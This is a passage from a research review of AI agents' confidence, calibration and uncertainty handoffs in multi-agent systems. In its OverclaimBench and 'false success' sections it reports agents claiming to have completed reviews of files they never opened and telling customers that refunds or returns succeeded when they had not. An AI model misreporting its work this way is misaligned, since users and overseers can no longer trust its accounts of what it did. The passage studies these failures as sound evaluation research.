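Since most of the patches failed, a prompt could improve calibration just by lowering every estimate. Kaddour and colleagues checked for this by comparing how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, so the prompt lowered them overall but barely helped separate good patches from bad. A statistical correction of GPT's standard estimates produced far better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01.

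The search seems to have helped the other two models distinguish good patches from bad ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, but chance could explain these differences (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

The forecasts remained poor even with the bug search. The three models had Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, while a forecaster who ignored the patches and always gave each model's overall success rate would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A developer who knows how often an agent succeeds on similar tasks is therefore better off using that rate than any of these estimates. The bug search also cost $0.52 per patch, more than twice the $0.23 for the standard review.

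### Search results and executed code

Kaddour's reviewers could not run anything, so they had to judge the code by reading it. Tools give an agent more evidence, but their effect on its confidence depends on the tool.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search made agents more overconfident than they were when answering directly, whether they were prompted to search or trained to do so with reinforcement learning. A code interpreter, which runs a program and returns the output, made agents less overconfident.

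The paper's explanation is that search results are noisy, while running code gives definite feedback. An agent that finds several pages on the right subject may take them as support even if none answers the question, and nothing corrects the mistake, whereas a program crash is harder to misread. The kind of problem may also matter, because questions that require a search differ from problems a program can solve.

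But running code supports only the claims that the code tests. The agent that rebuilt the OpenCode plugin ran its work only with a mock client, so the result was no evidence about the real program.

### What uncertainty reporting costs

An agent can report its confidence at every step instead of only at the end. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared three prompts for doing this, using five models and five benchmarks.

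The simplest prompt asked for a confidence level and an explanation with each action, and the program left both out of the record that the model read at later steps. The second prompt, from Zhang and colleagues, kept them in the record. The third also asked the agent to rate how incomplete the user's request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (missing critical details). The agent had to ask for clarification if it rated the request 0.5 or higher.

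Matsnev added the extra question because a single confidence number may not show why an agent is unsure. An agent told to "find me a shirt" might be unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts or because the user never gave a size. It should search carefully in the first case and ask the user in the second.

Average success fell from 28.6% with the first and simplest prompt to 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with the third. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and argues that the model must divide a limited amount of reasoning between the task and the reports. In runs where the third prompt failed and the first succeeded, the agent often debated at length whether the request was complete, then gave little thought to its action.

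The averages are weak evidence of a general drop in performance. Each comes from roughly 2,500 runs, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.6 points. The results for GPT-5.1 on the three standard benchmarks also don't show a steady decline.

| Benchmark | Confidence discarded | Confidence kept | Request check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 31.9% | 41.8% | 26.1% |
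| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 57.5% | 68.5% | 58.9% |
| REAL (copies of real websites) | 32.1% | 30.4% | 19.2% |

Success was higher on two of the three benchmarks when the confidence was kept in the record, and the losses occurred when the request check was used. Even the simplest prompt asked for confidence, so the study cannot show what agents lose by reporting it.

The request check made agents better at deciding when to ask. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld and measured F1, a score that rises when agents ask about vague tasks and falls when they ask about clear ones. The average rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on ALFWorld and from 0.18 to 0.46 on WebShop. But because half the tasks were vague, an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67.

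GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step was still too high on every benchmark with every prompt, and its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

### A score that measured the length of the run

Some researchers judge a whole run by multiplying the confidences from all its steps. This seemed to work very well for GPT-5.1 on ALFWorld, where Matsnev found an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96, depending on the prompt.

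Matsnev then replaced every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 1, and AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94. A score based only on run length, 1 divided by the number of steps, did better, at 0.96 to 0.99.

Failed runs on ALFWorld tend to be long, and each extra number below 1 makes a product smaller. The combined score was therefore mostly measuring length. (Matsnev's formula takes a root of the product to adjust for length, which would remove most of this effect, so the reported results fit a plain product better.)

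On WebShop, the real confidences beat run length by 0.02 to 0.05, so they added a little information. On REAL, neither was much use. Anyone who reports a high AUROC for an agent's confidence should first check how well the number of steps alone predicts failure.

### Reports on files the agent never opened

An agent that cannot predict whether it will succeed could still describe its work accurately afterward, since it has a record of what it did. Smyth and colleagues tested this with OverclaimBench, a set of five review jobs released in September 2026. One is a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, another is a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and the largest is a sprint plan based on 519 documents.

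The researchers tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The files fit within each proprietary model's context window. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line unique to it.

By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They wrote misleading reports on 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. They claimed that 52.8% of the incomplete reviews were complete, and they did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

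In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the proofs line by line, reported that number, and called the unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

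The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether gaps in the review mattered. Agents that had opened every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 77%. An honest report is therefore no sign of a thorough review, but it lets the reader know that someone still needs to look at the rest.

Asking for a probability would not directly address this failure, because the agent did not need to estimate which files it had opened. Its record already listed them. A program could check the report against that record before a user sees it, much as it can apply a confidence threshold more reliably than a model can.

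The rates would probably be lower on easier work. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to strain a reviewer, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behavior. The study shows that an ordinary request to describe the scope is not enough, but it did not test a stricter prompt, such as one that requires a list of unopened files.

### Sharing the reading among several agents

A single agent might skip files because there are too many to read. In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required the agent to hand part of the work to subagents (agents that it starts and directs) in one condition and prohibited this in another. Each condition had 600 runs.

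| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty, which is fair for the reviews that remained incomplete, where admissions of a gap fell from about 66 to 12. But a user sees all the reports, and the total number of misleading ones fell from about 276 to 183. Although a higher percentage of the incomplete reviews had misleading reports, this does not prove that delegation made any agent less candid, because the reviews that stayed incomplete may have differed from those that delegation completed.

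Delegation adds another difficulty because the main agent must rely on its subagents' reports, which can leave out how uncertain the subagents were.

### False success

An agent can also be wrong about the result itself. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows that it has not. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

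Advani analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models. False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, and it occurred in about 6% of all conversations. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned at length that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

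False success made up only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, for example by looking at their own device. This suggests that independent checking helps, but telecom was the only domain that allowed it and may also differ from the rest in other ways.

Developers often ask another model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tried five judges with five prompts each, and none could reliably tell false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judge the full task specification did not raise the AUROC.

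According to Advani, the judges trusted confident closing messages. Among failed conversations, they rated those that ended with a claim of completion as much more likely to have succeeded than those that ended with an admission of failure. Relying on the closing message is reasonable when an agent admits failure, but it doesn't help judges detect false successes, which end just as confidently as real ones.

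The closing message is only part of the problem. When Advani removed the message, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC as a judge rose from 0.58 to 0.64, which is still poor. To do well, a judge has to work out whether each action changed the right record in the right way. Some of the judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so current ones may do better.

A much simpler program, trained on the words and phrases in conversations with known outcomes, reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its alarms were false. Its AUROC also fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Like a correction for stated confidence, it needs labeled examples from the setting where it will be used.

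Advani also reports that judges did badly on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where the best AUROC was 0.54. But that test contained only failed runs, so a judge that correctly and confidently called every run a failure would still have scored 0.5.

### When the website says "Saved"

Checking the result is hardest when the system itself gives a wrong signal. For *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 519 pairs of tasks on copies of familiar websites. Each agent tried a task once on the normal site and once with an added obstacle, such as a slow response, a hidden button or a false success message. A competent user could still complete the altered task.

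The obstacles lowered the pass rates of six browser agents by 22.9 percentage points on average. Human participants' pass rate fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt at a smaller set of the tasks. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the runs with obstacles that an agent declared finished had failed. Some of those failures would have happened without the obstacles, since the agents failed 28% to 67% of the tasks on the normal sites.

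False success messages were the most damaging of the common obstacles, and agents failed 70% of the runs that contained one. In one such run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received a fake confirmation and declared the task finished at its fifth step. Checking the order's status would have shown that nothing had changed.

These agents had evidence for their claims, so a prompt that only asked whether they had evidence might not have stopped them. Yin and colleagues recommend that agents reread the relevant page before declaring a task finished, but they did not test a prompt that tells agents to do this.

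### Letting doubt trigger a second look

Stated confidence gives the most favorable results when it is used during the work, while the agent can still change course. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the model gives a confidence and an explanation with each action. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, usually between 80% and 95%, a program carries out the action. Otherwise, the program sends the explanation back to the model and prompts it to address its own concerns.

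The model then produces three new candidates, and the program adds up the confidence scores for each distinct action and divides by three. Suppose two candidates are to open a drawer, at 90% and 80% confidence, and the third is to check a shelf, at 95%. The drawer scores (0.90 + 0.80)/3 = 0.57 and the shelf scores 0.95/3 = 0.32, so the agent opens the drawer. The confidence and explanation stay in the record for later steps. If the agent has been working with only its most recent steps and is still unsure, the program gives it the full history and lets it try again.

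Zhang and colleagues compared success rates on 140 tasks from each of two benchmarks.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflection without a confidence trigger | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Majority vote of six samples at every step | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Confidence kept in the record, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
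| Full method | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The full method also improved calibration, lowering the ECE of last-step confidence from 0.31 to 0.17 on ALFWorld and from 0.34 to 0.19 on WebShop.

The agent's stated confidence accounts for only some of the improvement in success. A majority vote, which doesn't use stated confidence, produced more than half of the improvement on both benchmarks. The full method succeeded on about seven more tasks than the vote on ALFWorld and about eight more on WebShop. Reflection triggered by low confidence did beat reflection without that trigger, which suggests that low stated confidence at least helped the agent find steps worth reconsidering.

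On ALFWorld, the method solved 20 of the 51 tasks that the ordinary agent had failed, but failed 5 of the 89 that the ordinary agent had solved. In one of those 5, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk, but its confidence fell just below the threshold. Its reflection then raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and the agent went to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

The researchers also used the method to write longer research reports, where the gain was small. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score rose from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the reports, and the researchers left out the part of the benchmark that checks citations, so the result does not show that the reports contained fewer unsupported claims.

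The main drawback is extra computation. In a test of different thresholds with the full history available, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% increased success from 87.1% to 92.1%, but the share of steps that triggered reflection rose from 35% to 77%. At 95%, success fell to 90.0%. The reported number of model calls matches the number of steps that triggered reflection, so each reflection seems to have been counted as one call, although it produces at least three replies. If so, the agents at the 90% threshold generated more than three replies per step on average.

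The full method offsets some of this overhead by taking fewer steps. On tasks that both agents solved, it averaged 13.7 steps, compared with 16.2 for the ordinary agent. This matters most when actions are expensive or slow, as when an agent has to wait for web pages to load.

Reflection also raised the model's stated confidence more than 90% of the time, often by a larger amount in runs that went on to fail. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation": the model produces a plausible plan for a task it cannot solve, and its confidence might rise from 50% to 90%. The program then replaces the old confidence in the record with the new one, so at later steps the agent sees the 90% but not the earlier 50%.

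## Passing doubt from one agent to the next

In Zhang and colleagues' method, an earlier doubt could be lost at a later step because the program overwrote the old confidence. A doubt can also be lost when one agent hands its work to another, usually because of the format of the message.

Suppose a user asks for the birth country of the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight*. The first agent searches the web and finds two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. It leans toward Zimmer but isn't sure the user means him. Its output format has one field for the composer, so it enters "Hans Zimmer". The next agent receives the name, looks up Zimmer's birthplace and answers "Germany". The lookup was correct, but the message didn't mention a second composer.

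The example is adapted from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. It shows what they call "confidence laundering", in which an uncertain decision turns into a tidy query, field or answer that the next agent trusts more than the evidence justifies.

They also give a numerical version. An agent choosing among three search queries might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it sends only the most probable query, the message is the same in both cases, so the receiver can't tell from the query alone whether the choice was clear or nearly tied. A receiver with access to the search results might still notice the second composer. Shi and colleagues accept that such rechecking is often necessary, but it can't show how close the first agent's choice was.

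The paper reports that adding an uncertainty signal to the handoff made the receiving component less overconfident with every language model tested. Its text doesn't describe the task or how overconfidence was measured, so the result is evidence that the signal reduces overconfidence, but not of how much.

### A chain of four agents

Suppose four agents work in sequence. Each gets its own step right with probability 0.9, and the final result needs all four steps. If their errors are independent and nobody repairs a mistake, the result is right with probability

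0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66.

The last agent may still report 90% confidence, which is accurate for its own step but not for the whole result. How far off that figure is for the whole result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption about the four agents | Chance that the result is right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no repairs | 66% |
| All four always err on the same tasks | 90% |
| No two ever err on the same task | 60% |
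| Independent errors, and each receiver repairs half of the mistakes in the step before its own | 77% |

Passing on a running product (90%, 81%, 73%, 66%) would therefore give the right answer only in the first case.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty about a decision into a part that belongs to the current step and a part inherited from earlier ones. For the soundtrack question, the split is

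H(country) = H(country | composer) + I(country; composer).

H is entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread over the possible answers. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the composer would reduce the uncertainty about the country. Suppose the first agent gives equal probability to the two composers, who were born in different countries, and the second agent has the correct birthplace for each. The first term is zero and the second is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin flip. An agent that reports confidence only in its own lookup leaves out the second term.

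UProp estimates inherited uncertainty by sampling several whole runs and several alternative decisions at each step. Duan and colleagues found that this improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over methods designed for single answers, but the sampling requires many extra model calls.

### What a single number leaves out

The first agent could send "Hans Zimmer, 55%". The low number gives the next agent a reason to be careful, but it doesn't indicate whether the agent should ask the user which composer they mean, search for better sources or check the birthplace.

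The recipient of a confidence score may not know what it refers to. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to say whether a manager may approve a laptop purchase for a contractor. The policy passages it finds give limits for employees but contain little about contractors. The model's confidence is about its draft answer, but a human reviewer needs to know that the policy coverage is incomplete. Xia, Zhu and colleagues argue that human oversight cannot restore a signal that the system has already lost between two components.

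A short note could preserve more of an agent's doubt than a number: "Hans Zimmer. The soundtrack also credits James Newton Howard. Ask which composer the user means." This gives the next agent the alternative and a way to check it. A number is still useful alongside the note because a program can use it to decide when a check is worthwhile.

### Scores, written reasons and activations

Shi and colleagues compared several ways to pass a model's uncertainty to another component. Qwen-1.5B, a small open-weight model, searched the web to answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one source. The researchers ran each question 20 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and labeled the model's uncertainty as high if the answers were spread widely over the groups. A second component then tried to predict this label from what it received.

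| What the second component receives | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a confidence-like score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the first model's activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The written description conveyed more about the uncertainty than the score did, and the activations conveyed the most. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because uncertainty was high in 79% of the 600 questions for which the paper gives a breakdown. If the test had a similar mix, a component that always predicted "high" would have been as accurate as one using the written description and more accurate than one using the score.

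The test also doesn't show that a single number is generally a poor way to pass on doubt. The researchers created the label by applying a cutoff to one number, the entropy of the answer groups, so passing on that number would have given an AUROC of 1. The score used in the test tracked that entropy poorly. The second component also didn't have to act on its prediction, such as by searching again or correcting an answer.

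*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a later method from the same group, does test corrections. It passes on each candidate answer with its probability and a short list of numbers derived from the model's activations for that answer. A small trained program revises the probabilities as new evidence arrives. In one statistics problem, the first agent gave the wrong option, D, a probability of 92% and the right one, B, 5%. B rose to 77% after a worked solution arrived, and to 87% after a check of that solution. A handoff that contained only "D, 92%" would have left out B.

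The researchers compared LProp with two simpler handoffs, using Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the first agent read the opening third of the passage and the second agent received the rest. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Questions | Before new evidence | Probabilities only | With a text summary | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
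| BoolQ (1,000) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no reasoning (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
| MMLU, mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Passing only probabilities did clearly worse than the two richer handoffs on every set except mathematics, where there was little to gain. The text summary achieved most of LProp's improvement. It used 128 tokens to summarize the first agent's evidence and was not meant to describe its doubts, so the comparison shows that passing on content helps but does not test how well a written account of the doubts would work.

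LProp's lead over text may also be partly chance. In the paper's main comparison, which used the same questions, LProp got 831 right on BoolQ, 348 on StrategyQA and 281 in mathematics. The last two figures are below those for the text summary.

LProp did better on BoolQ than the method of Zhang and colleagues, which passes doubts between agents as text. That method answered 748 questions correctly and used about eight times as many tokens as LProp. But LProp had first trained on 4,096 BoolQ questions with known answers.

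LProp also needs access to the model's activations, and its trained parts work only with the model they were fitted to. In practice, developers who use closed models, or agents built on different models, can pass doubt on only as a number, a written note or both.

### Teaching the receiver to use the number

A confidence score helps only if the receiving agent changes its behavior in response. MASCAL, an October 2026 method built on Qwen3-8B, trains both the agent that sends the score and the agent that receives it (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*). In the basic arrangement, the first agent searches for the answer to part of a question, then passes on its answer, the supporting evidence and a probability that the answer is right. The second agent continues the search and answers the whole question.

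Training rewards each agent for right answers and for accurate confidence. The confidence reward is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so an agent does best by giving its true chance of being right. For the second agent, the training program also measures how much each word of its output depends on the first agent's probability, and strengthens learning at the words that depend on it most.

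After training, the second agent searched more when the first agent's confidence was low. When it reviewed complete answers, it revised low-confidence ones more often.

Fan and colleagues then hid the first agent's probability or replaced it with a random number, leaving the rest of the message unchanged. The last row of the table shows a system they trained on the same tasks without confidence estimates.

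| Probability the second agent receives | One report | Two reports combined | Review of logic answers | Review of math answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Hidden | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| Random | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |
| System trained without confidence | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |

Hiding the number lowered accuracy by nine points with one report and by more than six with two. Accuracy did not fall below that of the system that never had a number, as it might have if the agent had been trained to depend on a number that added little. The number itself therefore seems to explain most of the gain in these two arrangements, which involve searching.

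In reviews, by contrast, the second agent could check the reasoning, and it kept nearly all of its accuracy when the confidence number was hidden. A random number was worse than none, lowering accuracy in math reviews by another 4.4 points. Prompting an agent to trust other agents' confidence could therefore reduce accuracy if that confidence is poorly calibrated.

Fan and colleagues draw the same lesson from a version trained without one part of the calibration training. With two reports, that version did worse than the system without confidence scores. This evidence is weaker because they changed only the second agent's training, so the confidence scores it received should have been as accurate as before.

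How confidence was expressed also mattered. MASCAL calculates confidence directly from the model's scores for two special tokens. A version that wrote the probability as text was only 50.0% accurate with one report. On logic problems, the first agent's written number was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is discouraging for prompting, which usually has to rely on written numbers, although larger models may write better ones.

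The researchers also tested chains of four agents on questions that needed four linked facts. The system trained without confidence answered 17.2% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.67. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every question would score almost the same, so the overconfidence assumed for the last agent in the earlier calculation is realistic. MASCAL raised accuracy only to 20.2% but lowered the Brier score to 0.17. Its final confidence had an AUROC of 0.76, so a user could at least tell which answers deserved more trust.

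### Judges that mark down hedged answers

If a judge model gives lower scores to answers that express doubt, a developer who uses it to compare prompts may choose a prompt that removes the doubt.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested for this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. Each judge had a reference answer and only needed to mark the given answer correct or incorrect. The table shows how often five judges accepted answers written by GPT-4.

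| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% |

Four of the five model judges accepted hedged answers less often than plain ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. GPT-4 Turbo accepted them slightly more often. Hedging barely affected people, whose verdicts were correct 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, in a sample of 100.

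A judge model's penalty for hedging can reverse its comparison of two models. As the judge, Llama 3 70B chose the stronger of two GPT models 58.6% of the time when both gave plain answers. When only the stronger model's answers had hedges, that share fell to 22.8%. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the bias in some cases but did not remove it.

A judge rating helpfulness could reasonably mark down a hedge, since "I cannot provide a definitive answer" is less useful to a reader who wants one, but these judges had only to assess correctness. All five are now old models, and the penalty varied too much between them to predict its size in a current one. Advani found in 2026 that judges put too much trust in confident closing messages, which suggests that the problem persists, though some of those judges were also older models.

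### When reporting an error counts as making it

An agent that passes a doubt to another agent often has to repeat a wrong value, as in "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". A judge that flags every statement that contradicts the facts will count the repeated value as a hallucination.

Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, found that the judge in his own research had made this mistake. Three Claude Haiku 4.5 agents planned a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. In some trials the agents exchanged no messages, and in others each agent saw everything its teammates wrote. The original judge compared eight outputs from each trial with six facts about the trip. The share of facts contradicted rose from 28.9% without messages to 55.4% with full sharing, and Rodrigues originally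 concluded that sharing had spread the error.

He then had three other models label each fact again, separating wrong values that an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else.

| Wrong values, share of facts | No messages | Everything shared | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |
| Attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| Either | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |

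The whole increase came from agents attributing the wrong value to another source. Under full sharing, the judges examined 50 outputs by the booking agent's teammates. Of these, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and one gave the right city. The drop in assertions could be due to chance. Rodrigues withdrew the claim that sharing had spread the error.

No person has checked the new labels yet, and only ten of these trials used full sharing. The result also varies somewhat with the agents and the judges. When the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 40 teammate outputs adopted the wrong city. In a later set of 40 trials per condition with Haiku agents, sharing lowered assertions by 5.1 points when both Claude judges had to agree on a label, but raised them by 1.6 points when one judge was enough.

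The prompts had also told agents to flag discrepancies, which might explain why they reported so many. But sharing still increased the number of reported errors after Rodrigues removed those instructions.

He recommends measuring asserted and attributed errors separately, which takes no more judge calls than the original method. One test ran 16 trials per condition with Claude Opus 5.5 agents, and Opus 5.5 also acted as a judge. Sharing cut the proportion of facts that agents asserted wrongly from 15.6% to 1.8%, probably because the booking agent could see its teammates disagree. But the proportion of facts for which a wrong value appeared at all rose from 34.5% to 57.3%, so a judge that counted every mention would have rated the more accurate team as worse.

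## What discussion between agents does to confidence

In a discussion, unlike a one-way handoff, agents respond to each other. In the usual procedure, each agent first answers the question alone. In later rounds, it reads its peers' answers, often with their reasoning and stated confidence, and keeps or revises its own. The discussion stops when the agents agree or after a fixed number of rounds, and a program usually takes the majority answer.

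### Where confidence should rise and fall

Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, reports 70% confidence and makes mistakes independently of the other. They agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and when they agree, they are right 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). When they disagree, one of them must be right, and it is equally likely to be either, so both should lower their confidence to 50%.

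Average confidence stays the same, because 0.58 × 84% + 0.42 × 50% = 70%. Exchanging answers should sort the questions into safer and riskier ones without making the agents more confident overall. Average confidence should rise only if the discussion also makes the answers more accurate, for example because one agent finds an error in another's arithmetic. If the agents' errors are correlated, agreement should raise their confidence by less than in this example.

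### Both sides expect to win

When agents discuss a factual question, their accuracy may change along with their confidence, so a rise in confidence could be justified. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) avoided this problem in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* by using formal debates. One side wins and the other loses, so their chances of winning add up to 100%, and their average confidence should be 50% in every round.

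Ten models from early 2025 or before, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, took part in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each of its speeches, a model stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. By then it had read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds, but not the one from the current round.

The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. In one variant, each side could see the other's stated confidence. In another, the prompt added that the chance of winning was exactly 50%.

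| Debate | Confidence after opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| Two copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, confidence visible | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two copies, told "exactly 50%" | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

A model facing an equally capable opponent has a 50% chance of winning, but the models did not give that estimate unprompted. Stating the figure in the prompt corrected the average opening confidence and removed the cases in which both sides were above 75%. It had less effect on the later drift. Confidence still rose by 7 points, compared with 11 without the figure, mostly in the round after the models first read their opponent's case. Part of the rise may come from models that started too low, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash at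 36%, but the average still ended above 50%.

The instruction also told the models the correct confidence level. A developer can do that only when the odds are known in advance, and nobody knows the exact chance that a coding agent's patch will work.

Another prompt had nearly the opposite effect. It told models to think through why they would win and also why their opponent could. This mostly stopped the upward drift in confidence, which rose only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, but the starting level was still far too high. When models were falsely told that their opponent was highly skilled, their confidence started at about 64% and later rose by 6.7 points.

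These results measure debaters' confidence that they will win, which differs from confidence that a claim is true. A debater has a side to defend and has just written a speech in its favor. People in that position are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

### What agents do after reading their peers

Agents that are answering a question rather than defending a side often change their answers to match their peers, and their confidence gives little indication of whether the new answer is better.

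*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examined when agents in a discussion change their minds. The researchers used three copies of a small open-weight model in each discussion and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. They interrupted agents that had just read their peers' responses but had not yet written any reasoning, and forced them to answer. They then looked at the cases in which the agent changed its mind when left to continue.

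| Model | Forced answer already matched the new one, after reading peers | Same, after reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 49% | 13% |

In about half or more of the cases where an agent changed its answer, it was already leaning toward the new answer before it wrote any explanation. Asking an agent why it changed its mind may produce reasons that had little to do with the change.

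For Qwen, a peer's reasoning with the final answer removed shifted the agent's preference about twice as much as the bare answer did, so the agents were not simply copying conclusions.

The agents' answers also depended on how messages and peers were labeled. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two messages so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own earlier reply. If an agent were equally likely to choose either answer, this change alone would raise the probability of choosing the one in the relabeled text to 68% for Qwen and 79% for Gemma. This is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers presented as their own. Describing a peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record moved answers more than describing it as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public.

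*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested teams of ten identical agents that discussed hard math and college-level questions for three rounds. Each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning, and a reminder to evaluate them carefully because "they may be wrong". Agents still gave the most common answer from the previous round up to 85.5% of the time. Every discussion used the same wording, so the experiment can't rule out that the reminder helped somewhat, but it did not keep the agents independent.

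The table compares these discussions with a control in which agents revised their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. GSM-Hard consists of school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers difficult academic subjects such as college physics. The last column gives the difference in average confidence between agents that were right and agents that were wrong.

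| Model and questions | Confidence, alone → discussion | Accuracy, alone → discussion | Right–wrong gap in points, alone → discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 97.7% → 97.9% | 54.0% → 56.1% | 3.4 → 2.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 97.9% → 98.1% | 37.3% → 14.4% | 5.9 → 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 88.1% → 89.3% | 32.2% → 36.9% | 9.3 → 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 93.5% → 95.1% | 62.2% → 59.9% | 4.2 → 1.4 |
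| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 98.2% → 98.9% | 63.5% → 59.0% | 2.5 → 0.5 |
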